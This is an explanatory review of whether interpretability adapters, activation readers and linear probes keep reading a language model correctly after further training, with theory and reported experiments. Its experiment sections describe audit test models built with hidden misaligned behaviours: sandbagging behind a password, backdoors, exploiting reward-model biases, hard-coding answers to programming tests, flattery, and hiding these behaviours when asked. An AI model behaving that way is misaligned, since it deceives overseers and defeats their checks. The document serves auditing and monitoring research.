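# Whether inspection adapters stay valid after the underlying model is further trained

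## What inspection adapters are and what it means for one to stay valid

An inspection adapter is a small set of trained weights that a researcher attaches to a language model to find out what that model, or a close relative of it, has learned or is representing. Some adapters make a model describe its own learned behaviour in words. Others make a copy of the model interpret a different model's internal state. The researcher trains the adapter against one version of the model, but the developer usually goes on to change the model by fine-tuning it, putting it through reinforcement learning or merging it with other models. Because the adapter doesn't change with the model, it may no longer read the model correctly, and nobody can tell whether it does by looking at the adapter alone.

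The question concerns ordinary training, which is done for other purposes and can disturb the adapter only by accident. Deliberate attempts to defeat an adapter are a separate problem.

### Activations, checkpoints and further training

A language model breaks text into pieces called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. At each layer, the model computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the token's activation at that layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, an activation has 4,096 numbers. These numbers encode information about the text so far, but people can't read it directly.

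The activations depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Fine-tuning means training a model further on new examples after its main training, usually to give it a skill or a way of answering. This changes the weights, so the activations on the same sentence generally change too.

Further training includes fine-tuning and several related methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people prefer, or that a scoring model trained on people's judgements rates highly. Distillation trains one model on text generated by another, usually stronger, model. Merging combines the weights of separately trained models, or permanently adds an adapter's changes to the weights of the underlying model. A model produced by any of these methods is a successor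 of the model it started from.

Tsatsos (2026) studied four base models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Within months, each had at least two successors: the developer's own chat version and a reasoning model distilled from the base model. An auditor who had built a reading tool for the base model could rebuild it for each new release by collecting labelled examples, extracting activations and fitting again, or could reuse the old tool and hope it still worked. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is in a similar position. Its activation readers for frontier models usually start from an early snapshot of a model whose training then continues, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) mention in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

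An inspection adapter that no longer works still produces output, so output alone doesn't show that it is valid. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested classifiers that stayed frozen while the underlying model changed, and concluded that nobody would notice their failures without testing them again on the updated model.

### LoRA and the two adapter designs

The usual recipe for an adapter is low-rank adaptation, which Hu and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Each layer of a model multiplies its input by large matrices of weights. Full fine-tuning changes every entry of such a matrix W. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with

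W + BA

in place of W. If W has n_out rows and n_in columns, then B has size n_out × r and A has size r × n_in, where the rank r is a small number that the researcher picks. The pair contains r(n_in + n_out) trainable numbers, against n_in × n_out in W itself. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8 and gives 4,096 as a typical width. For a square matrix of that width, the adapter has 65,536 numbers and the full matrix 16.8 million, a ratio of 1 to 256. On GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

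An adapter adds a fixed correction, BA, to the weights W, and this sum is defined for any W of the right shape. An adapter trained on one checkpoint will therefore load without error onto a successor with the same architecture, whether or not it still works.

A self-report adapter attaches to the model under audit and makes it describe its own behaviour. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one in *Introspection Adapters*. They first fine-tuned several hundred test models from a common base, mostly Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a known behaviour or secret so that they could check an auditing tool's answers against the truth. They then trained a single LoRA adapter across all the test models. At each step, they loaded one test model's frozen fine-tuning changes, added the shared adapter, and adjusted only the adapter to make the correct description of that model's behaviour more likely.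 In the notation above, the working weights were W + Δ + BA, where Δ differed between test models and BA was shared.

In one example, an auditor adds the adapter to a model fine-tuned to act as a deceptive car mechanic and asks, "Do you have any unsafe behaviors?" The model answers that it downplays car safety issues. Building hundreds of test models costs far more than asking a new fine-tune a few questions, so the method makes economic sense only if one adapter works on many models.

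An adapter-based activation reader does not change the audited model. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a LoRA adapter on a copy of a model so that the copy could accept activations as part of its input and answer questions about them. An auditor runs the audited model on some text and records its activations. The auditor then writes a question for the copy, preceded by placeholder tokens, and adds one recorded activation at each placeholder early in the copy's computation. If h is the copy's own activation at the placeholder and v is the recorded one, the copy continues with h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖, where the bars denote a vector's length. This keeps the direction of v but discards its length. If further training changed only the lengths of the audited model's activations, the reader would therefore receive the same input as before.

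Their simplest demonstration uses a model fine-tuned to play the party game Taboo by giving hints about a secret word without revealing it. The auditor passes the model's activations to the reader and asks, "What is the secret word?" The reader outputs "tree".

Some readers of this kind are not adapters in the strict sense. For Claude Haiku 3.5, Karvonen and colleagues retrained all the weights of the copy instead of adding a LoRA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders use two trained copies, one to describe an activation in words and one to rebuild the activation from the description. Both methods are still relevant here because people apply the trained readers to models other than the exact one they were trained on.

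Further training affects the two designs differently. With a self-report adapter, it changes the weights that BA corrects, so the adapter may no longer suit the model. With an activation reader, the reading copy stays the same and only the incoming activations are unfamiliar. The training of a self-report adapter already includes hundreds of small changes to the base model, whereas Karvonen and colleagues trained their readers only on activations from the original model and then applied them unchanged to fine-tuned versions.

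### Linear probes as the simplest case

Much of the evidence about stale readers comes from a humbler tool, the linear probe. A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher fits to activations to detect one property, such as whether a request is harmful. It gives each activation x a score

w · x + b

where w is a list of learned weights, one for each number in the activation, and b is an offset. A score above some threshold, by default zero, counts as a detection. A few hundred labelled examples are enough to fit one.

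Unlike an adapter, a probe changes nothing in any model and produces no text. But like an activation reader, its weights stay frozen while the activations move, and a researcher can calculate the effect of that movement. The probe's score changes only when an activation moves along w, so, as Tsatsos points out, movement of any size at right angles to w has no effect. Probes are also easy to test in bulk. Duan evaluated 2,520 combinations of model, monitored property, update, layer and training sample. Adapters take more work. Karvonen and colleagues needed about ten hours on one high-end graphics processor to train a reader for a model with 8 billion parameters, and Shenoy and colleagues had to build hundreds of test models before they could train theirs.

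Results about probes apply only in part to adapter-based readers, which could be more or less robust than probes. An adapter-based reader is a whole language model, so it can use patterns that a single weighted sum would miss, and it might still work after shifts that ruin a probe. But it can also fail in more ways, because it can add its own inferences, while a probe only extracts one property already laid out in the activations. Anthropic's summary of the activation-oracle work gives the example of a model that has picked up several facts about a user without ever combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. A reader trained on demographics might draw that conclusion itself and attribute it to the model. Probe results are even weaker evidence about self-report adapters, which take no activations from outside and work by changing what the host model writes.

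### Four questions about validity

"Does it still work?" covers at least four questions, and a reader can pass one while failing another.

The first question is whether the information is still in the activations. Further training may remove a distinction that the model used to represent. If it does, no reader will recover that distinction, and the reader's design is not the cause of the failure.

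If the information is there, the standard measure of whether the old reader still ranks cases correctly is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it averages over lenient and strict thresholds, and a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms needs a strict one. Duan therefore also recorded the share of true cases caught when only 1% of negatives are flagged. For probes that detect harmful prompts, the median update lowered AUC by only 0.024 but lowered this catch rate by ten percentage points.

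Further training can make a probe's threshold unreliable without changing how the probe ranks cases. If training adds 2 to every score, for example, AUC stays the same, but many harmless cases now score above a threshold of zero. Tsatsos found something similar when moving probes for harmful requests from base models to distilled successors. On a set of prompts not used to train the probes, AUC shifted by at most 0.042 in any of the four model families, but the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the probes flagged rose from a range of 29–42% to 38–68%. The starting rates were already poor because the probes used their default, untuned threshold. Still, an auditor who checked only AUC would have judged the transfer a success and missed the increase in false alarms.

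The last question, whether a reader's statements are true, applies only to readers that produce sentences. These statements are often false even before the model is further trained. Shenoy and colleagues found that when their adapter is applied to a model with no planted behaviour, it tends to report behaviours from the adapter's training set. Karvonen and colleagues' readers frequently give an answer even when their confidence is low, because they were not trained to express doubt. Natural language autoencoders get the theme of a passage right more often than the details, and may name a particular king where the text mentions only his dynasty. So a false statement about a successor does not prove that the reader has gone stale. The reader's error rate on the successor has to be compared with its error rate on the original checkpoint.

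Developers of natural language autoencoders track how well an activation can be rebuilt from its description, and a high score suggests that the description is informative. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined a released autoencoder for Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5-7B. Its descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect rebuild. Dingeto then altered specific claims in the descriptions one at a time and detected an effect on the rebuilt activation for only about 2% of them. The test has low sensitivity, so the real share is probably higher. But a description can evidently contain a false detail and still score almost as well, so a steady score on a successor model would not show that the reader's statements about that model are true.

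### Why a refitted reader is the needed control

If an old probe does badly on a later checkpoint, either the model has lost the information or it now represents it in a way the old probe can't detect. These call for different responses, but the old probe's score can't distinguish between them. To tell which has happened, researchers can train a new probe of the same kind on the later checkpoint, using the same examples. If the new probe succeeds, the old one is stale; if it also fails, the information has probably been lost.

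Dingeto found both outcomes. After continued training, old probes fell to near chance, although the information remained fully recoverable. When a different objective pulled the model's activations towards their own reconstructions, newly trained probes lost accuracy too. Staleness seems to be the more common problem in ordinary fine-tuning. Duan retrained probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cases, and the median probe recovered 98% of the lost AUC.

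The control is useful even when nothing appears to be wrong. In Qwen2.5-14B, one of the families Tsatsos tested, the probe's AUC rose from 0.899 on the base model to 0.926 on the chat version, but a probe trained directly on the chat version reached 0.951. The chat model's activations separated harmful from harmless prompts more cleanly than the base model's did. Comparing the old probe's two scores would not have revealed that it captured only part of this gain.

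A refitted reader has limits as a control. When a refitted linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that no linear probe can use, or at a layer that the probe does not read. Refitting a self-report adapter properly also takes a lot of work, because it requires building a new collection of test models from the new checkpoint. Self-report adapters also require checking whether the successor still behaves as the test model did. If further training has removed the planted behaviour, an adapter that no longer reports it is correct.

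## How further training can break a fixed adapter, in theory

Further training changes the weights of the model that hosts a self-report adapter and the activations that an activation reader takes as input, so the adapter and the reader can fail in different ways.

### Interference between weight changes

Two linear layers are enough to show how a self-report adapter can go wrong. Let W1 and W2 be the original weights of the layers, D1 and D2 the changes that further training makes, and A1 and A2 the adapter's corrections, each standing for a whole product BA in the earlier notation. For an input x the model computes

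(W2 + D2 + A2)(W1 + D1 + A1)x

Within a layer, the changes simply add: the first layer's output contains A1x whatever D1 is. Across layers they multiply. Subtracting the output of the same model without the adapter, (W2 + D2)(W1 + D1)x, leaves the adapter's effect:

W2A1x + A2W1x + A2A1x + A2D1x + D2A1x

The terms without a D already existed when the researcher trained the adapter. The new cross terms, A2D1x and D2A1x, are the parameter interference. In A2D1x, the adapter's second correction acts on a signal that further training has altered. In D2A1x, the altered second layer acts on a signal that the adapter added.

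Suppose each matrix is a single number, with W = 1 and A = 0.2 in both layers. For an input of 1, the adapter's effect is 1.2² − 1² = 0.44. If further training adds D = 0.1 to both layers, the effect becomes 1.3² − 1.1² = 0.48. If D = 1, it becomes 2.2² − 2² = 0.84. The cross terms contribute 0.4D, so a small update barely changes the adapter's effect, while one as large as the original weights nearly doubles it. However, the large update also raises the model's output without the adapter from 1 to 4, so the adapter's effect falls from 44% of that output to 21%.

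With full matrices, direction matters as well as size. A rank-8 correction responds to only 8 directions of its input, out of 4,096 in a model of that width, and A2D1x is zero if D1x has no component along them. If D1x pointed in a random direction, only about 1/512 of its squared length would lie along those 8 directions. Interference would then be unlikely, but a self-report adapter has to respond to what fine-tuning has changed. Without cross terms, it would add the same vector to every host model's output for a given question, and any difference between two hosts' answers would have to come from the hosts themselves.

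So a self-report adapter depends on the same interaction that can break it. When Shenoy and colleagues trained one adapter across hundreds of test models, they were in effect tuning the cross terms between it and those models' fine-tuning changes. The adapter should therefore work best after further training that resembles those changes, and there is no such reason to expect it to work after a very different update.

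In a nonlinear layer, further training can interfere with the adapter's change even within that layer. For example, suppose a unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. If the input is 0.1 and the adapter adds 0.2, the output rises by 0.2. If further training has lowered the input to −0.5, the adapter raises it only to −0.3, so the output stays at zero and the adapter has no effect, even though its weights are the same.

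For smooth functions and small changes, the interaction is approximately DᵀHA, where D and A are now the full lists of weight changes and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes curvature. Halving both changes cuts this term to a quarter. *AdaRank* (2025), a paper on model merging, uses the same expansion for the loss and finds interfering directions spread broadly across the components of a weight change, so removing a few large components would not eliminate the interference. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that, in a linearised network, one task's weight change has almost no effect on the outputs for another task's inputs if the two tasks use separate features. A self-report adapter can hardly meet that condition, because its task is to describe what other training has put into the model.

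In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) measured the interaction in real language models. They predicted the combined model's logits, its raw scores for each possible next token, by adding the logits of the two separately changed models and subtracting those of the base. The interaction is the difference between the predicted and actual logits. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, on code prompts, interaction made up a share of the total change in output that was about six percentage points higher when they combined a code adapter with a safety adapter than with a maths adapter. On maths prompts there was no difference.

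The gap also depended on the template around the prompt. On a set of public code prompts it was 6.9 points, but it shrank to 0.3 when the researchers put the same prompts in the instruction template used to train the adapters. For the same reason, an auditor who tests an old self-report adapter only with questions formatted as in its training might miss interference. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) write the reused model as the same sum of base, update and adapter for ordinary task adapters. They lost accuracy when they reused old adapters on updated bases, and they attribute the loss to the neglected interaction.

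### Four ways a fixed reader can fail

If further training moves an activation h by δ, a linear probe's score w · h + b changes by w · δ. Four kinds of change can make the probe fail, and they require different repairs.

A translation moves every activation by the same vector t. Every score then changes by w · t, so only the threshold is wrong, and correcting b is enough to repair the probe. Suppose the scores of harmful and harmless prompts are normally distributed around +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of zero flags 16% of harmless prompts. Adding 1.5 to every score raises this to 69%, while AUC stays at 0.92.

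*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) points out that the final layer's biases can exactly cancel a translation t, leaving every output of the model unchanged. Adapter-based readers may be more sensitive to the translation than probes are. Karvonen and colleagues' reader receives only the direction of an activation, and adding t generally changes that direction by different amounts for different activations, so there is no single offset to correct.

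A rotation turns all the activations together. It preserves the distances between them and the information they carry, but w now points in the wrong direction. A new probe can recover all of that information. The same is true for any change of the form h′ = Mh + t with an invertible matrix M, because a probe with weights w′ = (M⁻¹)ᵀw and offset b′ = b − w′ · t gives exactly the old scores. Refitting can therefore distinguish a stale probe from a real loss of information.

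Information is lost when training maps cases that used to be distinct onto the same activations, or buries the difference between them in noise. Then no choice of w and b will help. But a linear refit can also fail when the information is still there. Lee and Kondor placed two hidden features, each +1 or −1, in a 64-dimensional space and tested whether probes could detect if the features were equal. A linear probe scored 0.501, which is chance, while a probe that could also use products of coordinates scored 1.000.

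The remaining failure occurs when the successor has learned something that was absent from the reader's training, such as a new secret, and the reader may have no way to express it. A probe for harmful requests will either miss the new component or register it only as a change in how harmful the request is. Refitting on the old labels doesn't help, because they include no examples of the new concept. A reader that writes sentences could in principle name something unfamiliar, but it could also substitute a familiar description.

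Lee and Kondor's experiments illustrate how narrow a set of probes can be. They trained eight probes, for toxicity, sentiment and six categories of harm, and found that 1.4% of the direction for privacy violations lay within the space the probes could detect. When they transferred only the detectable part of the activations to a smaller Qwen model, a classifier for privacy violations reached an AUC of 0.68. It reached 0.95 with the full activations, so most of the information lay outside what the eight probes measured.

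### How much a rotation should cost

Tsatsos derives a simple prediction for rotations. Suppose a probe's scores for positive and negative cases follow two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, whose means lie d′σ apart. The number d′ is the separation of the classes in units of their spread. Now draw one positive and one negative case at random. The difference between their scores has mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2, so the probability that the positive case scores higher is

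AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Assume that the activations of each class form a Gaussian cloud with the same spread in every direction, and that the two clouds are the same size. Suppose the probe's direction w initially lies along the line between their centres. If that line then turns by an angle θ while the probe stays fixed, the distance between the centres measured along w is multiplied by cos θ. The spread along w stays the same, so the probe's separation d′ is also multiplied by cos θ.

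An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to d′ = 1.81. A 30° rotation lowers d′ to 1.57 and the AUC to 0.87, while an 80° rotation lowers d′ to 0.31 and the AUC to 0.59.

| Rotation | Share of separation kept | Predicted AUC, starting from 0.90 | Predicted AUC, starting from 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 30° | 87% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 45° | 71% | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 60° | 50% | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 80° | 17% | 0.59 | 0.66 |
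| 90° | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The cosine is nearly flat at small angles, so the first 30° of rotation reduce it only a little and further rotation reduces it much more. Tsatsos measured rotations of 17° to 35° in released successors, small enough that the reduction is still minor.

The assumption of round clouds matters a great deal, and real activations don't satisfy it: a few coordinates typically have much larger values than the rest. Suppose the rotation mixes the direction that the probe was reading with another direction, along which the spread is s times as large. The share of separation kept is then

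cos θ / √(cos²θ + s² sin²θ)

which equals cos θ only when s = 1. For a rotation of 30° and a starting AUC of 0.90, s = 0.2 gives a predicted AUC of 0.90, or almost no loss. With s = 5 the prediction is 0.66. The angle alone therefore says little about whether a probe still works.

The total distance that activations have moved doesn't determine how much a probe's output changes, since w · δ = 0 for any movement δ perpendicular to w. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 4,095 independent directions are perpendicular to any given w. A random movement of length 64 typically has a component of only about 1 along w, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. Lee and Kondor call the set of directions that a whole group of probes ignores its probe-invisible subspace. Movement within that subspace doesn't affect the probes' outputs, but the probes will miss the signal if it moves there. An adapter-based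 reader can respond to many more directions, so movement is more likely to affect its output.

### Why successors may share coordinates

A fixed adapter depends on particular activation directions keeping their meaning, but a model's task doesn't determine those directions. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, describe a two-layer linear network that computes W2W1x. For any invertible matrix g, the weights W2g⁻¹ and gW1 give the same output but change the hidden activation from W1x to gW1x. Transformers have a similar freedom. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025), once the normalisation layers are in a suitable form, any rotation of the activations that pass between layers gives an equivalent model if the weights change to match.

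Lee and Kondor prove a partial converse. If two models give identical output scores, an invertible affine map (a linear map plus a translation) turns one model's final-layer activations into the other's. The proof requires that the activations span their whole space and that the output matrix has full rank. The result is exact only for the final layer. Auditors often read activations from the middle of a model, where Lee and Kondor accept that the relation may be looser.

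Adapters also depend on this arbitrary choice of coordinates, so an adapter can fail on a model that behaves exactly like the one it was trained on. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shuffled the coordinates of Qwen2.5-1.5B and flipped some of their signs, adjusting the weights so that the model's outputs stayed the same. A LoRA adapter for classifying sentiment was 94.5% accurate on the original model but 62.2% accurate on the altered one, compared with 52.5% with no adapter. When Sweeney applied the same shuffle and sign flips to the adapter, its accuracy returned to 94.4%.

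Models trained from different random seeds need not end up with the same coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small language model, each trained from a different seed. The rotation that best matched two versions' activations was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. McCann also tested a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a learned set of features. In most layers, one version's autoencoder rebuilt another's activations less accurately than simply guessing their average. After a single rotation, it recovered 85–99% of the variation. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) similarly reports that pretrained models arrange examples in similar ways but have very little similarity coordinate by coordinate.

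A successor, by contrast, starts with its parent's coordinates, and ordinary training creates little pressure to change them. A change of coordinates that doesn't affect the output doesn't affect the loss either, so the loss has no slope in that direction. Each step of plain gradient descent is therefore perpendicular to that direction, as *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) derives.

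Sweeney's comparisons of released models fit this argument. In successors of a common base, 96.2% to 100% of coordinates still matched the same coordinate of the parent better than any other. DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model based on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B matched that parent in every coordinate, but it matched Qwen2-1.5B, a separately pretrained model of the previous generation, in only 0.2%. Separately pretrained models can still have slightly aligned coordinates. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched individual units across models and found an average correlation of 0.27, against 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference appeared in all 12 pairs they tested, but it is far too small for a fixed reader to carry over from one model to another.

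*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) summarises experiments on image classifiers in which researchers branched two runs from one checkpoint and checked whether error stayed low along a straight line between the final weights. Sharing only the random initialisation was enough for the smallest network, but the larger ones also had to share the first 3% or 20% of training. An adapter trained on a finished base model is well past that point, but one trained on a very early snapshot may not be.

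The gradient argument also has gaps. Steps that are each perpendicular to the symmetry direction can still add up to a rotation, because that direction changes as the weights move. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient separately for each weight, so their steps need not be perpendicular. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) argues that the link between symmetries and the quantities that training conserves is more complicated than earlier work suggested.

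Such rotations happen in practice because training is noisy. It estimates the gradient from small samples of data, and *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (2023) shows that the resulting errors send the weights on a random walk among equally good solutions. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, calculated the speed of this walk for several simple networks. The speed increases with the variance and dimension of the data that the network has learned to ignore. Where there is an explicit formula for the rotation, its rate grows with the cube of the learning rate, so a learning rate ten times smaller would make the drift per step a thousand times slower. If large models behave similarly, brief fine-tuning at a low learning rate should preserve coordinates much better than a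 long stretch of pretraining.

McCann measured this once over such a stretch, from step 3,000 to step 143,000 of a single Pythia-70m run. A dictionary fitted at the earlier checkpoint explained 91% of the variation there, a score of 0.91. At the later checkpoint it scored −0.86, again worse than guessing the average, and a rotation brought it back to 0.73. The average cosine between each axis and its rotated version was 0.72, which corresponds to a turn of about 44°. Under the round-cloud assumptions, such a turn would lower a probe's AUC only from 0.90 to about 0.82. A dictionary tolerates much less error because it has to rebuild the whole activation. This was one layer of a very small model, but it shows that a shared starting point doesn't keep the coordinates fixed permanently.

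An adapter may stop working well even when the model's coordinates survive further training. Sweeney trained a sentiment adapter on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and moved it to the ordinary base model, where it raised accuracy from 54.9% to 84.4%. An adapter trained on the base model and moved to the math model raised accuracy only from 63.0% to 65.4%, although 96.2% of the coordinates matched. Fitting a new alignment between the two models didn't improve that result, so mismatched coordinates are probably not the cause. Interference between the adapter and the mathematical training is one possible explanation.

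## Experiments with adapters that make a model report its own behaviour

Researchers test a self-report adapter on fine-tuned models that they did not use to train it. Each of these models is the base model with some further training, so every test shows whether the adapter still works after that training. The further training is usually short, though, and teaches a single behaviour.

### Diff Interpretation Tuning

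Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach as Diff Interpretation Tuning in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. A "diff" is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's. They made 4,760 fine-tunes of a small model, each with a rank-1 LoRA. Each fine-tune's output constantly mentioned one topic, such as the NBA, but only when a message began with a secret numerical code. They trained a single rank-16 adapter on 4,660 of the fine-tunes to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?", asked without the code, and kept the other 100 for testing.

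A language model graded the answers from 1 (almost unrelated to the true topic) to 5 (nearly identical). On Qwen3-4B, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter needed many training fine-tunes to score this high. It scored 2.32 when trained on 36 and 4.17 when trained on 291.

Goel and colleagues then changed the type of further training. The same adapter scored 4.79 on fine-tunes of rank 64, although it had been trained only on rank 1. When they taught the topics by full-parameter fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the score fell to 2.75. The models had still learned their topics, but the adapter often failed to report them. An outside model that read their replies to 20 questions, each preceded by the code, guessed the topics with an average score of 4.53. On Gemma3-4B, however, the same switch lowered the adapter's score only from 4.82 to 4.58. The experiment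 doesn't explain the difference between the two models. A larger adapter hardly helped, so the cause is probably not a lack of capacity.

Changing what the fine-tunes had learned lowered the scores much more. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter on fine-tunes that had each read 100 short stories about one invented news event. It scored 4.22 at summarising the events in unseen fine-tunes of this kind. But the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news fine-tunes, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic fine-tunes. Asking the models directly, with no adapter, gave 1.00 and 1.21. An adapter of this kind can therefore still work when the training method changes, at least in some models, but be useless for a different kind of behaviour.

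### Training one adapter on many kinds of behaviour

Goel and colleagues attributed this to small and uniform training data. Shenoy and colleagues used a larger model and a much more varied collection of 682 test models.

| Category | Models | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when fixing spelling |
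| Heuristic following | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful role-play | 100 | Downplays fire risks |
| Benign role-play | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence, with harmless quirks as distraction |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only when given a password |

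The training minimises the loss

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)]

Here M is the base model, Δᵢ is the frozen weight change of test model i, A is the adapter, x is a question about the model's behaviour and y is the correct description. E averages over all the test models and questions, so one A has to lower the loss for hundreds of different Δᵢ. Training therefore rewards transfer across fine-tunes, and success on a new fine-tune gives little reason to expect the adapter to keep working after other changes to the model.

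A second training stage discourages false reports. Shenoy and colleagues set aside 10% of the behaviours, asked the adapter about them, and had a language model score the answers from 1 to 10. They formed pairs in which the better answer scored at least 7 and beat the worse one by at least 2 points. They also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. They then trained the adapter on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, using the adapter's earlier probabilities as a baseline. This stage raised the rate of correct reports both on behaviours like those in training and on unfamiliar ones.

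The main adapter was trained on six of the eight categories, leaving out the sandbagging and obscured harmful models. Adding more categories did not reliably help. In one comparison, including the benign role-play models lowered the average rate at which adapters reported misaligned behaviours in an outside benchmark from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that training on a hundred harmless models biases the adapter towards reporting harmless behaviour.

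Training on more categories of behaviour also helped far more with familiar kinds of behaviour than with new ones. On Qwen3-14B, increasing the number of categories from one to seven raised the rate of correct reports from 20.5% to 64.4% on held-out models with the types of behaviour used in training. On the outside benchmark, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

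### Results on unfamiliar models

That benchmark, AuditBench, contains 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's geopolitical interests, and was also trained not to admit it. Shenoy and colleagues gave a language model agent various auditing tools and allowed it ten guesses per model. With their main adapter, on Llama 3.3 70B, the agent guessed correctly in 59% of cases. It reached 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with activation oracles, which read the model's activations.

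Without the agent, the adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models. This measure is lenient because an auditor who doesn't know the truth would still have to pick the correct description out of many wrong ones. The agent's success rate is closer to what an auditor would experience, although allowing ten guesses is also lenient.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on nine models that follow harmful requests if the user writes them in a cipher. The adapter had not been trained on encrypted text. A language model condensed the adapter's answers into five guesses, which included the harmful behaviour in 57.8% of runs. The adapter reported that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests, but never mentioned the cipher. Goel and colleagues had found a similar limit when they trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic. It got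 none of 100 right on any of five models.

Another test used a model with 52 habits that exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training. Over 100 questions, the model reported 16 of the habits with the adapter and 2 without it. Even with the adapter, it never stated that their aim was to obtain high reward scores. The adapter had been trained only on models with a single behaviour to report, so even a partial list went beyond its training.

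The last two models came from an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, in which one team trained models to sandbag and ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter, these models reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models, which do not sandbag. But the details were wrong and typically followed the pattern of the sandbagging models in the adapter's training, as in "I will answer current events questions incorrectly unless a password is included". The comparison also lacked harmless models as a control, and Shenoy and colleagues accept that some other shared feature could explain the higher rate.

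### Behaviours from before and after the adapter's training

One of Shenoy and colleagues' experiments comes closer to testing what happens when a model changes after the adapter is finished. It used two models with behaviours from AuditBench. One praised everything that Anthropic researchers submitted, and the other hard-coded the expected answers to impossible programming tests. Neither model reported its behaviour when asked directly.

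In one condition, the researchers trained an adapter on fine-tunes of the ordinary base model and then applied it to two models that had each acquired one of these behaviours. The adapter named the behaviour in 22% of answers for one model and 26% for the other. In the other condition, they used each model with the behaviour as the base. They fine-tuned it into a new set of test models, trained a new adapter on those without labelling the original behaviour, and applied the adapter to the base. This adapter named the behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers.

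A behaviour present in every training model can't help an adapter tell those models apart, and here it was never the correct answer, so one would expect a lower rate. Shenoy and colleagues were surprised that the rate wasn't zero.

The result gives developers a reason to keep an old adapter after training a new one. If they build each new adapter from the latest successor, its baseline includes everything the model has already learned, and the adapter may be less likely to reveal it. The evidence is thin, since it covers two behaviours and adapters trained on only two categories without the preference stage.

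The more direct test would be to train a model further on something unrelated, then check whether the adapter still reports a behaviour it reported before. Shenoy and colleagues report no such test.

### Sensitivity to how a model was fine-tuned

An independent evaluation of the adapter released for Qwen3-14B found much less consistent results. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) applied the adapter to seven models with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 questions, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if any of the five answers named the behaviour. The hit rate ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 39%.

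The adapter's hit rate could differ greatly between similar behaviours. It was 100% for a model that inserts French phrases into English replies and 0% for one that switches entirely to French when given a trigger. For the second model, at least 99% of the adapter's answers confidently described some other behaviour. Across all eight models, 59% of answers were false reports of this sort.

Kutsyk and Zieliński then used a different LoRA recipe to retrain the model that inserts French phrases. The original recipe used rank 16 on all 40 layers. The new one used rank 64, a larger value of the setting that scales the weight change, and only the first 31 layers. The behaviour was the same, but the adapter's hit rate fell from 100% to 10%. It was 4% when the new recipe was applied to all 40 layers. An adapter trained specifically for each model still had a hit rate of at least 61% with every recipe,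 so the model had not simply failed to learn the behaviour.

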